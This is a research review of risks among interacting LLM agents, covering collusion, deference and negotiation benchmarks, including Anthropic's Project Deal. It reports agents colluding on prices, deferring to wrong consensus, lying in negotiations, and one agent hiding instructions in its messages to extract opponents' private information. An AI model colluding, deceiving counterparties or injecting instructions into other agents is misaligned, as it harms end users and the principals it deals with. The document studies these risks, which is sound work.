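# Power imbalance, deference and collusion among interacting LLM agents

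## How LLM agents come to deal with one another

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot uses an LLM to converse with one person, while an LLM agent is a program that uses one to choose actions, such as sending messages, making offers or setting prices, in pursuit of a goal. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

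As people and firms hand more work to agents, those agents encounter other agents. Researchers worry that a more skilled or better placed agent may take advantage of the others, or that a group may rely too much on a confident or dominant member. They also worry that agents may cooperate in ways that harm people outside the group, which is roughly what economists mean by collusion.

LLM agents deal with one another in three settings. In one, they act for different principals. Ana wants to sell a sofa for as much as she can get, Ben wants to buy one cheaply, and each has an agent negotiate for them. The agents exchange offers until they agree or give up, and Ana and Ben bear the consequences.

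Agents can also work as a team, usually for a single principal. A family planning a holiday might use one agent to find flights, another to find hotels and another to check the total against the budget. The family cares about the quality of the finished plan, not how well the flight agent does for itself.

Finally, agents can compete in a market. Suppose two web shops sell the same kettle, and each has an agent that checks the other shop's price every morning before setting its own. Even if the agents never exchange a message, each one's price affects what the other shop earns.

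### How much of this already happens

The best documented interaction between agents is delegating tasks. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google launched in April 2025, lets an agent publish a description of what it can do, so that agents from other companies can find it and delegate work to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), companies already use A2A in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses it to pass long tasks to agents inside apps. The foundation hosts the standard, so it has reason to promote it. It counts at least 150 organisations as supporters of A2A, but they may not have deployed it.

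Bargaining over real money is rarer. In Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). Outside such experiments, a shopping agent mostly deals with a retailer's checkout page, and users tend to keep control of the spending. In a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), only 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it.

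Putting many agents in one place does not guarantee much interaction. *Superminds Test* (2026) counts over two million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But *Interaction Theater* (2026) analysed comments from several thousand of them and found that 65% of the comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post above them, and only 5% belonged to a threaded conversation.

### How the agents' goals fit together

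The risks of an interaction depend on whether the agents have the same goal. In a shared-goal interaction, all the agents rank the possible outcomes in the same order. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents on a team that wins or loses together share a goal, but two agents trying to win the same single prize do not, because their interests are opposed. In a strictly competitive interaction, such as chess, one agent can gain only what another loses. Game theorists call such games constant-sum because the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

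Every case in between is mixed-motive, meaning the agents agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. Suppose Ana would sell her sofa for anything above $100 and Ben would pay up to $150 for it. Both prefer a sale at any price in that range to no sale, but Ana wants a higher price and Ben wants a lower one.

The relationship between sellers in a market is usually mixed-motive too, although it looks competitive. Suppose each kettle costs the shops $20, and 100 customers a week buy from the cheaper shop, splitting evenly when the prices match.

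| Prices | Weekly profit of each shop |
|---|---|
| Both charge $28 | $400 and $400 |
| Both charge $30 | $500 and $500 |
| One charges $28, the other $30 | $800 for the cheaper shop, nothing for the dearer |

Each shop has a reason to undercut the other, but both do better if both charge $30 than if both charge $28. The shops' extra $200 a week comes from the customers, who have no agent in the game. In a strictly competitive game, the two shops would have nothing to gain by cooperating, so collusion between them would not be a concern.

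### An argument from human groups

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that dealing with other agents can undo an AI system's alignment, meaning that it acts in keeping with human intentions and values. On this account, an agent that serves its user well alone may stop doing so once it has to get along with other agents. Alignment therefore depends on the agents a system interacts with, although developers tend to treat it as something an agent either has or lacks. Three of the paper's claims concern power, reliance and collusion.

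1. Agents differ in capacity, and in groups such differences create hierarchies. A few dominant agents, and the users behind them, collect most of the rewards.
2. Groups over-rely on confident or powerful members. The others check less and share less of what they know, so that one member's mistakes and objectives spread to everyone.
3. Agents that are supposed to compete may find it easier to reach their objectives by cooperating, at the expense of end users.

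The dangers can also combine, the authors add, when a well-behaved agent becomes subservient to a powerful and manipulative one.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own, so these claims rest on the work it cites. For its claims about hierarchies, it cites a sociological study of oligarchy in political parties and Pierre Bourdieu's work on class and taste. For over-reliance, it cites Belschak, Den Hartog and De Hoogh (2018), on how ethical leadership affects Machiavellian employees, and Murphy, Blyth and Fiedler (1992), on how groups use the technical competence of their leaders and members. For its claim that groups drift towards the views of strong leaders and grow more extreme, it cites work by Anderson and colleagues (2001) and Berndt and colleagues (1984) on discussions among children.

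The paper's evidence from language models mostly concerns collusion. It cites Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who found that LLM pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level on their own. It also cites a simulation by Zhao and colleagues (2023) as a sign that winner-takes-all competition shapes how LLM agents behave. The paper therefore has direct evidence for collusion, but its claims about hierarchy and over-reliance depend on an analogy between people and programs.

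In an appendix, Carichon and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind the analogy "may not transfer directly to AI agents" and that readers should treat them as hypotheses to test. Yet in the body of the paper they write of "the inevitability of new risks". Studies of employees and schoolchildren cannot establish that such risks are inevitable in software.

Some transfer is still plausible. Language models learn from human writing, including the deference in it, and many are prone to sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth. There is also some evidence from groups of LLMs. *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a review of the weaknesses of LLM teams, cites work in which agents adopted a wrong consensus or deferred to apparent authority, even though some of them had started with the correct view.

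Other explanations of human behaviour fit agents badly. An employee may defer to a boss for fear of losing a job, but an agent has no job to lose. Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. The members of a team may all be copies of one model, so five matching answers may all contain the same error. Some tricks work only on software. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information.

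Studies of humans could therefore overstate some dangers and miss others. A proper test of over-reliance would use only LLM agents. It would keep one agent's accuracy fixed, vary only how confident it sounds, and count how often the others abandon correct answers for its wrong ones.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, more than 40 authors writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, start from game theory instead of social psychology. They sort failures by whether the people in charge want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how much the agents' objectives overlap.

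Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same objective to achieve it. Conflict is the failure of agents with different objectives to cooperate. This broad definition covers any mixed-motive outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off, even if there is no hostility. If Ana's and Ben's agents fail to agree on a sale when any price between $100 and $150 would have suited both, that counts as conflict. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as cooperation between sellers.

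One example of conflict comes from tests by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which LLM agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a limited allowance of pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are now more than two years old, so the figure is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of today's agents.

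The paper also lists seven risk factors that can cause such failures. Two of them, information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, concern what agents know and whom they can believe. Three concern the group as a whole: network effects, through which errors spread; destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops; and emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. The other two are selection pressures, which favour undesirable behaviour in training or in the market, and multi-agent security, which covers attacks that are possible only when agents interact.

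Of the three worries that opened this section, only collusion has its own heading in this scheme. Over-reliance on a dominant member counts as miscoordination if it makes the team fall short of its shared goal, and the error spreads through network effects. Taking advantage of a weaker agent is harder to place. Suppose Ben's agent is the better negotiator and gets the sofa for $102. No other outcome would help Ana without making Ben worse off, so the sale lies on the Pareto frontier and does not count as conflict, even though Ana has done badly. Hammond and colleagues treat such cases separately as an ethical problem they call agentic inequality, in which people with more powerful agents, or more of them, may out-negotiate or exploit everyone else.

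### Why tests of single agents miss these failures

Developers mostly check for honesty, refusal of harmful requests and similar behaviour in a single agent talking to one user, as *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) notes. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input.

A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows what such checks miss. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on US driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both copies, and each then chose what to do. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models.

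Testing either specialised driver among drivers from its own country would have revealed little wrong, because the fault arises only when the two are combined. However, the researchers chose conventions that clash and gave the drivers no chance to agree on one beforehand, so 31 in 40 is not an estimate of how often agents miscoordinate in practice.

The other failures also require more than one agent. Deference means giving up one's own answer because another agent gave a different one. Conflict can arise even when each agent is perfectly loyal, since Ana's agent and Ben's agent may both follow their instructions exactly and still lose the sale.

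A tester can use a script to play the other agents and see how one agent first reacts, for example whether it gives way when an invented colleague gives a wrong answer. This doesn't show what happens once the other side reacts in turn. Whether two shops stay at $30 depends on what the rival's agent does after a price cut, and on what the first agent has come to expect from earlier cuts. A script has to fix those responses in advance, but they are what the tester needs to find out.

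Recent comparisons suggest that agents that seem well behaved alone can behave less well in groups. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents in assigned roles on the same 12 tasks. The groups did better on the business goals but followed their behavioural guidelines less closely. The tasks deliberately set business goals against safety guidelines, so the result is stronger evidence about work under that kind of pressure than about routine work.

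Testing agents together is laborious because there are so many combinations. If a group can include copies of the same model, ten models make 55 possible pairs and 220 possible trios, and each can be tested with different roles, instructions and speaking orders. Agents from rival companies will also interact once deployed, so Hammond and colleagues expect that developers may have to coordinate their safety tests, though concerns about commercial secrets could prevent this.

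## Social skill in negotiation and how it is measured

An agent's social skill is its ability to get results through other agents, by modelling, persuading or bargaining with them. Negotiation is a convenient place to measure it because a deal ends in a price or a contract that a tester can score. But a final price mixes several abilities. Take the sale in which Ben's agent got Ana's sofa for $102, although Ben would have paid $150. Any of these could explain it:

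- Ben's agent may have inferred that Ana needs the sofa gone by Friday. To test inference, researchers compare an agent's private reasoning with what the other side actually wants.
- It may have turned that knowledge into a good offer, such as collection on Thursday in return for a lower price. Here the test is whether an agent gets something back when it gives the other side what it wants.
- It may have opened at $60 and kept the haggling near that figure. Negotiators call this anchoring, and it shows up as a strong link between the first price and the last.
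- It may have raised its offers in small steps while Ana's agent came down in large ones. Testers can record the size and timing of each concession.
- Ana's agent may have failed to hold firm and accepted an offer it should have refused. A simple measure is how often an agent turns down the opening request.

### Running and scoring a price negotiation

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one LLM agent play a buyer and another a seller, haggling over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both prompts give the retail price and the product's features. Only the seller's prompt gives the wholesale price and says not to sell below it, and only the buyer's prompt gives the budget and says not to exceed it.

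The buyer opens, and then the seller and buyer take turns. After each round a separate model, GPT-4o, reads the messages, identifies the current proposed price and judges whether the buyer has accepted, has refused or is still negotiating. If there is no deal after 30 rounds, the negotiation counts as a refusal.

The main score is the price reduction rate:

price reduction rate = (retail price − agreed price) ÷ retail price

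One product in the set is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. If the agents agree on $25,000, the buyer saves $1,995 off the retail price, so the price reduction rate is 1,995 ÷ 26,995, or 7.4%. Buyers want a high rate and sellers a low one.

A rate of 7.4% is a better result for the buyer than it sounds, because the wholesale price is only 20% below retail and the seller could not have gone lower without a loss. Of the $5,399 between the two prices, the buyer got 37% and the seller kept 63%. The rate therefore depends on the product's margin as well as on the bargaining, so it compares two agents fairly only if they negotiate over the same products.

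The price reduction rate also leaves out failed negotiations, so a seller that refuses every discount scores very well on the few sales it makes.

### The consumer-market results of 2025

Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate with one another and with copies of themselves, across 50 products and five budgets. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came next, and GPT-3.5 was weakest in both roles. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date.

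The relation between general ability and bargaining may last longer. Among six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger models got better deals in both roles. Across models, a combined negotiation score correlated at 0.93 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but this figure is rough because it comes from at most nine models.

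Even in this simple game, which model did best depended on the measure. Despite its prices, o3 closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4o-mini made the highest margin per sale but lost so many sales that this reduced its total profit. GPT-4.1 earned the most overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller moved the average price reduction rate by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Both comparisons hold the weakest model fixed, so the gap might be smaller among strong models. The set-up may also have contributed, because the prompt told the seller its own cost, while the buyer had to guess how low the seller could go.

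Mismatched pairs showed the same lopsidedness. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, negotiated with itself, the average discount was 6.1%. Compared with the prices it reached with itself, three weaker buyers paid it 1% to 2% more, and three weaker sellers accepted 7% to 14% less from it. These percentages refer to the sale price, and since the seller's costs are fixed, its profit falls by a much larger percentage. If the Camry's price dropped by 10%, from $25,000 to $22,500, the seller's profit would shrink from $3,404 to $904. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that all the pairs completed, and houses, with an average price above $1.2 million, dominate it.

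The same buyer agents also bargained less hard when they had more money. Larger budgets led to smaller average discounts, with a difference of nearly nine points between budgets. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked. The seller then anchored its offers to that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. A low score can therefore result from the budget in the instructions as well as from a weak model.

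### Creating value and claiming it

Most contracts cover more than a price. To score them, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates each side's surplus, which is the deal's value to that side minus its walk-away value (what it would get if the talks failed). The pie is the sum of the two surpluses, and a side's pie share is its surplus divided by the pie.

Ana's limit is $100 and Ben's is $150, so their pie is $50. At $102, Ana's surplus is $2 and her pie share is 4%. Changing the price can't make the pie bigger. But if delivering the sofa would cost Ana $10 and is worth $30 to Ben, a deal with delivery makes the pie $70, and some price leaves both better off than they were without delivery. Finding that deal is value creation, while getting the larger part of the pie is value claiming.

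*PieArena* uses scenarios adapted from business-school courses, including job offers, a patent-style licence and haggling over a single price. Each side gets at most six rounds of messages and does not see the other's walk-away value. The researchers ran 13 LLMs against one another and fitted a statistical model that gives each LLM a single skill score. The share of the pie an agent can expect depends on the difference between its score and its opponent's. An agent that leads by 0.4, for example, can expect about 60%.

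The calculation also corrects for who speaks first and for advantages that come with a role. Between equally skilled models in the price-haggling scenario, one of the two roles could expect about 62% of the pie. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage and left the first speaker with an expected share of about 46% when the role gave no advantage. Ranking the models by raw results would have counted some of these effects as skill.

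To measure value creation, the researchers had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, then compared the deal's combined value to both sides with the maximum possible. They did the same with 23 pairs of business students. Some agents also had a scaffold, meaning extra prompts that made them track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round.

| Pair | Share of the largest possible pie | With the scaffold |
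|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Two business students | 87.4% | not applicable |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was among the stronger models when it negotiated over several issues with different opponents, but two copies of it negotiating with each other missed a fifth of the value they could have created together. An agent can evidently be good at claiming value but mediocre at creating it. The scaffold helped weaker models most, so part of the apparent difference in skill between models comes from how developers set up the agents.

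The students also negotiated against GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie and the students 39.7%, over 68 sessions. The students always played the seller, so GPT-5's larger share could come from its skill, from an advantage of being the buyer, or from both. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8% after extra coaching, and GPT-5, with its scaffold, took 46.2%. This difference is not statistically significant, but 40 sessions are too few to show that the two sides were equally good.

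This scale may partly measure skill at bluffing. Lie rates, as judged by another LLM, differed widely between models. Grok 4's was about 11%, for example, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40%. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to claim more of the pie, by about 1.9 points for each standard deviation of extra lying. Lying was often more common in haggling over a single price, where an agent can invent a rival quote that nobody can check.

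### A benchmark for ideal play

Comparing agents with one another shows which is better but not how good any of them is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) instead compares them with a benchmark from game theory. In its supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The benchmark is the game's equilibrium, which economists have worked out. It describes how the two would bargain if both reasoned perfectly and learned what they could from each other's offers.

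The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In the main set, each model played against itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, but they took about three rounds, while ideal players would need 1.25. Each company's top model did better than its oldest one. The top tier achieved 98.9% of the maximum joint profit and the lowest tier achieved 91.0%. The lowest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top tier accepted none.

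More capable agents therefore created more value, but capability was a worse predictor of who got it. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Since both sides are the same model, an uneven split reflects how the model behaves in each role rather than a difference in skill. Qwen's flagship seems to bargain weakly as a seller. It kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other companies' flagships, even though it created nearly as much value as they did. But the three Qwen models differed widely from one another, with the buyer's share ranging from 53% to 91%.

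As in the consumer study, the seller's model appears to matter more than the buyer's. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer got 37.9%. Replacing the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered this to 35.2%, a drop of under three points. Swapping the two models' roles moved the split by roughly 17 points, which implies that a GPT-5.2 buyer gets about 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. Weakening the seller therefore reduced its share by about 14 points.

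The patience assigned to the agents influenced the split more than any property of the models did. The researchers gave each agent a discount factor, which represents its patience, and told both agents both figures. At 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as only $90 if the deal comes one round later, and at 0.4 it counts as $40. These figures explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment deliberately produced, though that share is so high partly because the researchers chose a wide range of patience. Still, a principal can change how much its agent claims by editing one number in the prompt, without making the agent any more skilled.

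### Knowing what the other side wants

If negotiation skill were a single ability, an agent that understood its opponent better should get better deals. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer and a seller, both run by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, colour, interior and warranty. In each trial, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term. They told the buyer, the seller, both or neither the other side's priorities, and ran 100 trials of each version.

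A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants the luxury interior should offer it in return for a higher price. Each side's score below runs from 0, for a contract no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
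| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained from it. The seller's score fell by less than twice the standard error, so the harm to the seller is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. An informed buyer did hardly better than an uninformed one.

The agents had understood what they were told and paid attention to it. Cosentino and colleagues used a model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their private reasoning, and compared these beliefs with the other side's five strongest preferences. Among informed buyers, accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation.

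The agents failed when making offers. For each new offer, the researchers measured how far it moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good trade does both, but when agents made a concession, their own gain was typically around zero or negative. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got little or no compensation in the price. Their final prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those of sellers whose buyers gave way on those terms.

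The agents anchored on the first price named. In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price followed the first price either agent named much more closely than it followed how much the two sides cared about price. An agent can therefore do well against such opponents by opening high or low, without any insight into them.

The researchers tried reminding the agents to ask for something in return, using a template that made both agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the Pareto frontier. Each proposal made sense alone, but the agents did not build on one another's proposals.

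The study tested two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and, in a replication, DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of GPT-5 came close to the largest possible pie in *PieArena*, so some models can find trades that suit both sides. Using private knowledge to improve one's own side of the deal is a different skill, and newer models may or may not have learned it.

A program can also bargain well without understanding language. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models alongside purpose-built negotiation programs in a simulated freight market. Several of these programs follow explicit rules to open with an ambitious price and make each concession a fixed fraction of the one before, such as $80, then $40, then $20. Of the two strongest programs, one calculates which price has the best expected result, and the other imitates the offers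 of a stronger program. The language models lost significantly to these two in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

The tournament suggests that when only price is being negotiated, a consistent rule for making offers can beat fluent conversation. It provides no evidence about the largest commercial models, because the language models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation, where one of them repeatedly ran out of time.

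### The agent that asks and the agent that holds

Several of these results hint that the side giving something up affects the outcome more than the side trying to get it. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In their game, a holder agent has $100 and is told to keep as much as possible, though it may donate if it thinks that reasonable. A requester agent tries to raise money for a cause, and may argue or appeal to emotion but may not threaten or deceive. Each agent has up to ten turns.

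Each of the fifteen agents played every other agent in both roles, for 1,049 games in total. Every requester met weak and strong holders, and every holder met weak and strong requesters, so the researchers could separate the requester's effect from the holder's. The following invented example shows how. Each number is the average amount, in dollars, that one holder gives one requester.

| | Requester X | Requester Y | Holder's average |
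|---|---|---|---|
| Holder A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holder B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Requester's average | 30 | 40 | 35 overall |

1. Start from the overall average, $35.
2. Compare each holder's average with it. Holder A is $30 below and holder B $30 above. Variance is the average of the squared distances, so the holders contribute 30², or 900.
3. Do the same for the requesters. They are $5 below and $5 above, so they contribute 5², or 25.
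4. Check whether the two effects together explain each pairing. For B and Y they predict 35 + 30 + 5 = 70, which is right. If Y had got $90 from B, the extra would belong to the matchup, meaning that Y does unusually well against B in particular.
5. Let each pair play several times. Any differences between games of the same pair come from chance and from whatever else varies between games.

In the example, the holders account for 900 of the total variance of 925, or 97%. Real data need one more correction, because chance alone would make some agents' averages differ. The result for the 1,049 games follows.

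| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which agent holds the money | 47% |
| Which agent asks | 2% |
| The particular matchup | 3% |
| Differences between games of the same pair | 48% |

A few unusual agents inflate the gap between holder and requester. Three holders never lost a game and gave away almost nothing, while two models the researchers had trained for persuasion were unusually generous as holders. Without these agents, the split is 22% for the holder and 4% for the requester. The holder still matters about five times as much, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 8.9 times.

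Sadab and colleagues also changed what the requesters wrote. Requesters asked on behalf of one person in half the games and for a group in crisis in the other half. They named an individual in 80% of turns in the first version and 44% in the second, but the money barely changed, at 19.8% and 22.0% of the endowment. This rules out a large effect of asking for one person rather than a group, but a requester that searched for the best possible message might do better.

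### What makes a holder hard to move

Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to give away less, with a rank correlation across agents of −0.73 between first-turn refusal rate and amount given away. Holders that first gave $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% for those that first gave more than $50.

Training can remove or create this firmness. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations in which the assistant was always the one persuading and so almost never refused anything. The model then gave away 83.5% of its money as a holder, up from 12.4%. They also trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on the replies of two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%.

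After the small model was trained as the holder, a better requester gained very little. Against the untrained model, an ordinary requester took 90.6% of the money and one trained to ask took 99.0%. Against the trained model, the ordinary requester took nothing and the trained one took 2.1%. So a small model can resist a trained persuader, at least in a game where refusing is always the right answer. The trained model kept everything in 98% of its games, in effect by refusing every request. In a sale, an agent that did this would miss deals that its principal wanted.

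Success as a requester was a poor predictor of success as a holder. The correlation between the two was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with fifteen agents, though a sample this small could also miss a moderate link. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder. A single skill score would hide this weakness, as would a test of persuasion alone.

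### Who has the power

The holder's 47% share of the variance and the requester's 2% measure how much the outcome changes when one agent from this group replaces another in each role. Power asymmetry is the difference in how far each agent can determine the outcome, so these shares do not show that the holder has more than twenty times the requester's power. If all fifteen holders had been copies of the same model, the holder's share would have been zero, although each could still have refused every request. Similarly, the requesters' small share may only mean that these fifteen were about equally persuasive.

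The rules of this game give the holder its power. The holder has the money and loses nothing by refusing, while the requester has nothing to trade and no threat to make. Models differ in whether they use that power when they are the holder. A principal whose agent controls a budget is therefore likely to gain more from choosing and training that agent than from screening the messages it receives.

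Sadab and colleagues note that the requester might account for more of the outcome if it could supply evidence or make binding commitments. Part of the holder's influence on the outcome may also reflect how strictly each model obeys the instruction to keep the money. The researchers did not run the game with a neutral instruction, such as to give whatever seems reasonable, which would have shown how much this obedience matters.

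## Whether people with weaker agents end up worse off

Negotiation benchmarks show that some agents bargain better than others, but no one in them has a real stake in the cars or contracts being negotiated. The best direct evidence on how much people lose by having a weaker agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which involved real people and their own belongings.

### How Project Deal worked

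In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, the company's LLM, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions.

The agents traded for a week on Slack, an office messaging service. They took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they never consulted the people they acted for.

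Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same participants. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants answered a survey about the results before learning how the markets differed and which market's deals would be carried out. It was one of the all-Opus markets, and participants then handed over the goods they had sold in it.

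Random assignment matters because people who pay for a better model may also have better things to sell. The same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, which let Anthropic compare that person's results with each model. Nobody had to honour the deals that Haiku made, so the losses below are what people would have lost if a mixed market had been the real one.

### What the stronger model was worth

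Participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. One was a broken folding bike, which the same buyer bought for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

A larger analysis covers all 782 deals in the four markets and separates the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Each is more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because expensive items also raise the average gap in dollars.

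The two effects nearly cancel when both sides have the better model. If two Haiku agents would agree on $20 for a lamp, adding the estimated effects to $20 gives the prices for the other pairings of models.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

When a better agent gets a better price, it mostly moves money from one person to another. The extra deals it makes may leave both sides better off.

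Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers and sellers, the price gaps overstate how much better it haggled. There is weaker evidence that Opus made items more likely to sell. The difference was about seven percentage points, and if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, which is not a good reason to conclude that there was no effect.

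Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear benefit. Items from sellers who asked for hard bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduces the advantage to about $1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Participants chose their agents' styles, so this result is less certain than the comparison between models.

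### Whether the losers noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. An average near the middle is weak evidence of fairness, because deals unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. Satisfaction with the deals is more informative. It was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

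Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. The difference would have been statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 had ranked the Opus result higher. A moderate preference for the Opus results could easily have gone undetected in so small a group.

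People who ranked the Haiku result higher may still have noticed the worse prices. They compared whole bundles of goods, and someone may reasonably prefer the market in which they got the book they wanted, even if they paid $3 more for it. The survey shows that worse prices did not reliably make people less happy, though not that people would miss the difference if they saw both prices for the same item side by side.

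### From a skill gap to lasting inequality

A few dollars lost in an office market is a small example of the agentic inequality that Hammond and colleagues warn about. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, also count unequal access to agents as a cause of it. The worry about lasting inequality rests on four premises:

1. Access to good agents stays unequal.
2. A more skilled agent gets its principal a better outcome, at the expense of people with weaker agents.
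3. People with weaker agents do not notice, and so do not switch.
4. The advantages compound, so that early winners pull further ahead.

Project Deal tests whether an agent's skill changes outcomes and, in part, whether people who do worse notice. It can't test whether access to better models stays unequal, because Anthropic provided the models for free. Nor can it test whether advantages compound, because everyone started with the same budget and the markets closed after a week. It also varied only the agents' quality, since every participant had one agent, whereas in a real market one side might have hundreds.

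The study also didn't include anyone without an agent, so "worse off" here means worse off than with Opus. A Haiku user may still have done better than by not trading at all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, point out that users trade the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Someone who would never spend an evening haggling may sensibly accept a slightly worse price from a cheap agent.

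### Will access stay unequal?

Cheap models keep improving, and Sharp and colleagues accept that a "good-enough" tier may suffice for most everyday tasks. The supply-chain negotiations run by Liang and Xu provide some support, as they suggest that a cheap model can largely avoid the worst mistakes. Among their three lowest-tier models, the two that do not reason step by step before answering were involved in loss-making contracts in 36.2% and 20.0% of negotiations. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, was 2.9%.

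But the split of a deal depends on the difference between the two agents. A cheap model that improves only as fast as the expensive one still gets the smaller share. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, they always reached a deal and earned about 97% of the possible joint profit. Yet GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in that role.

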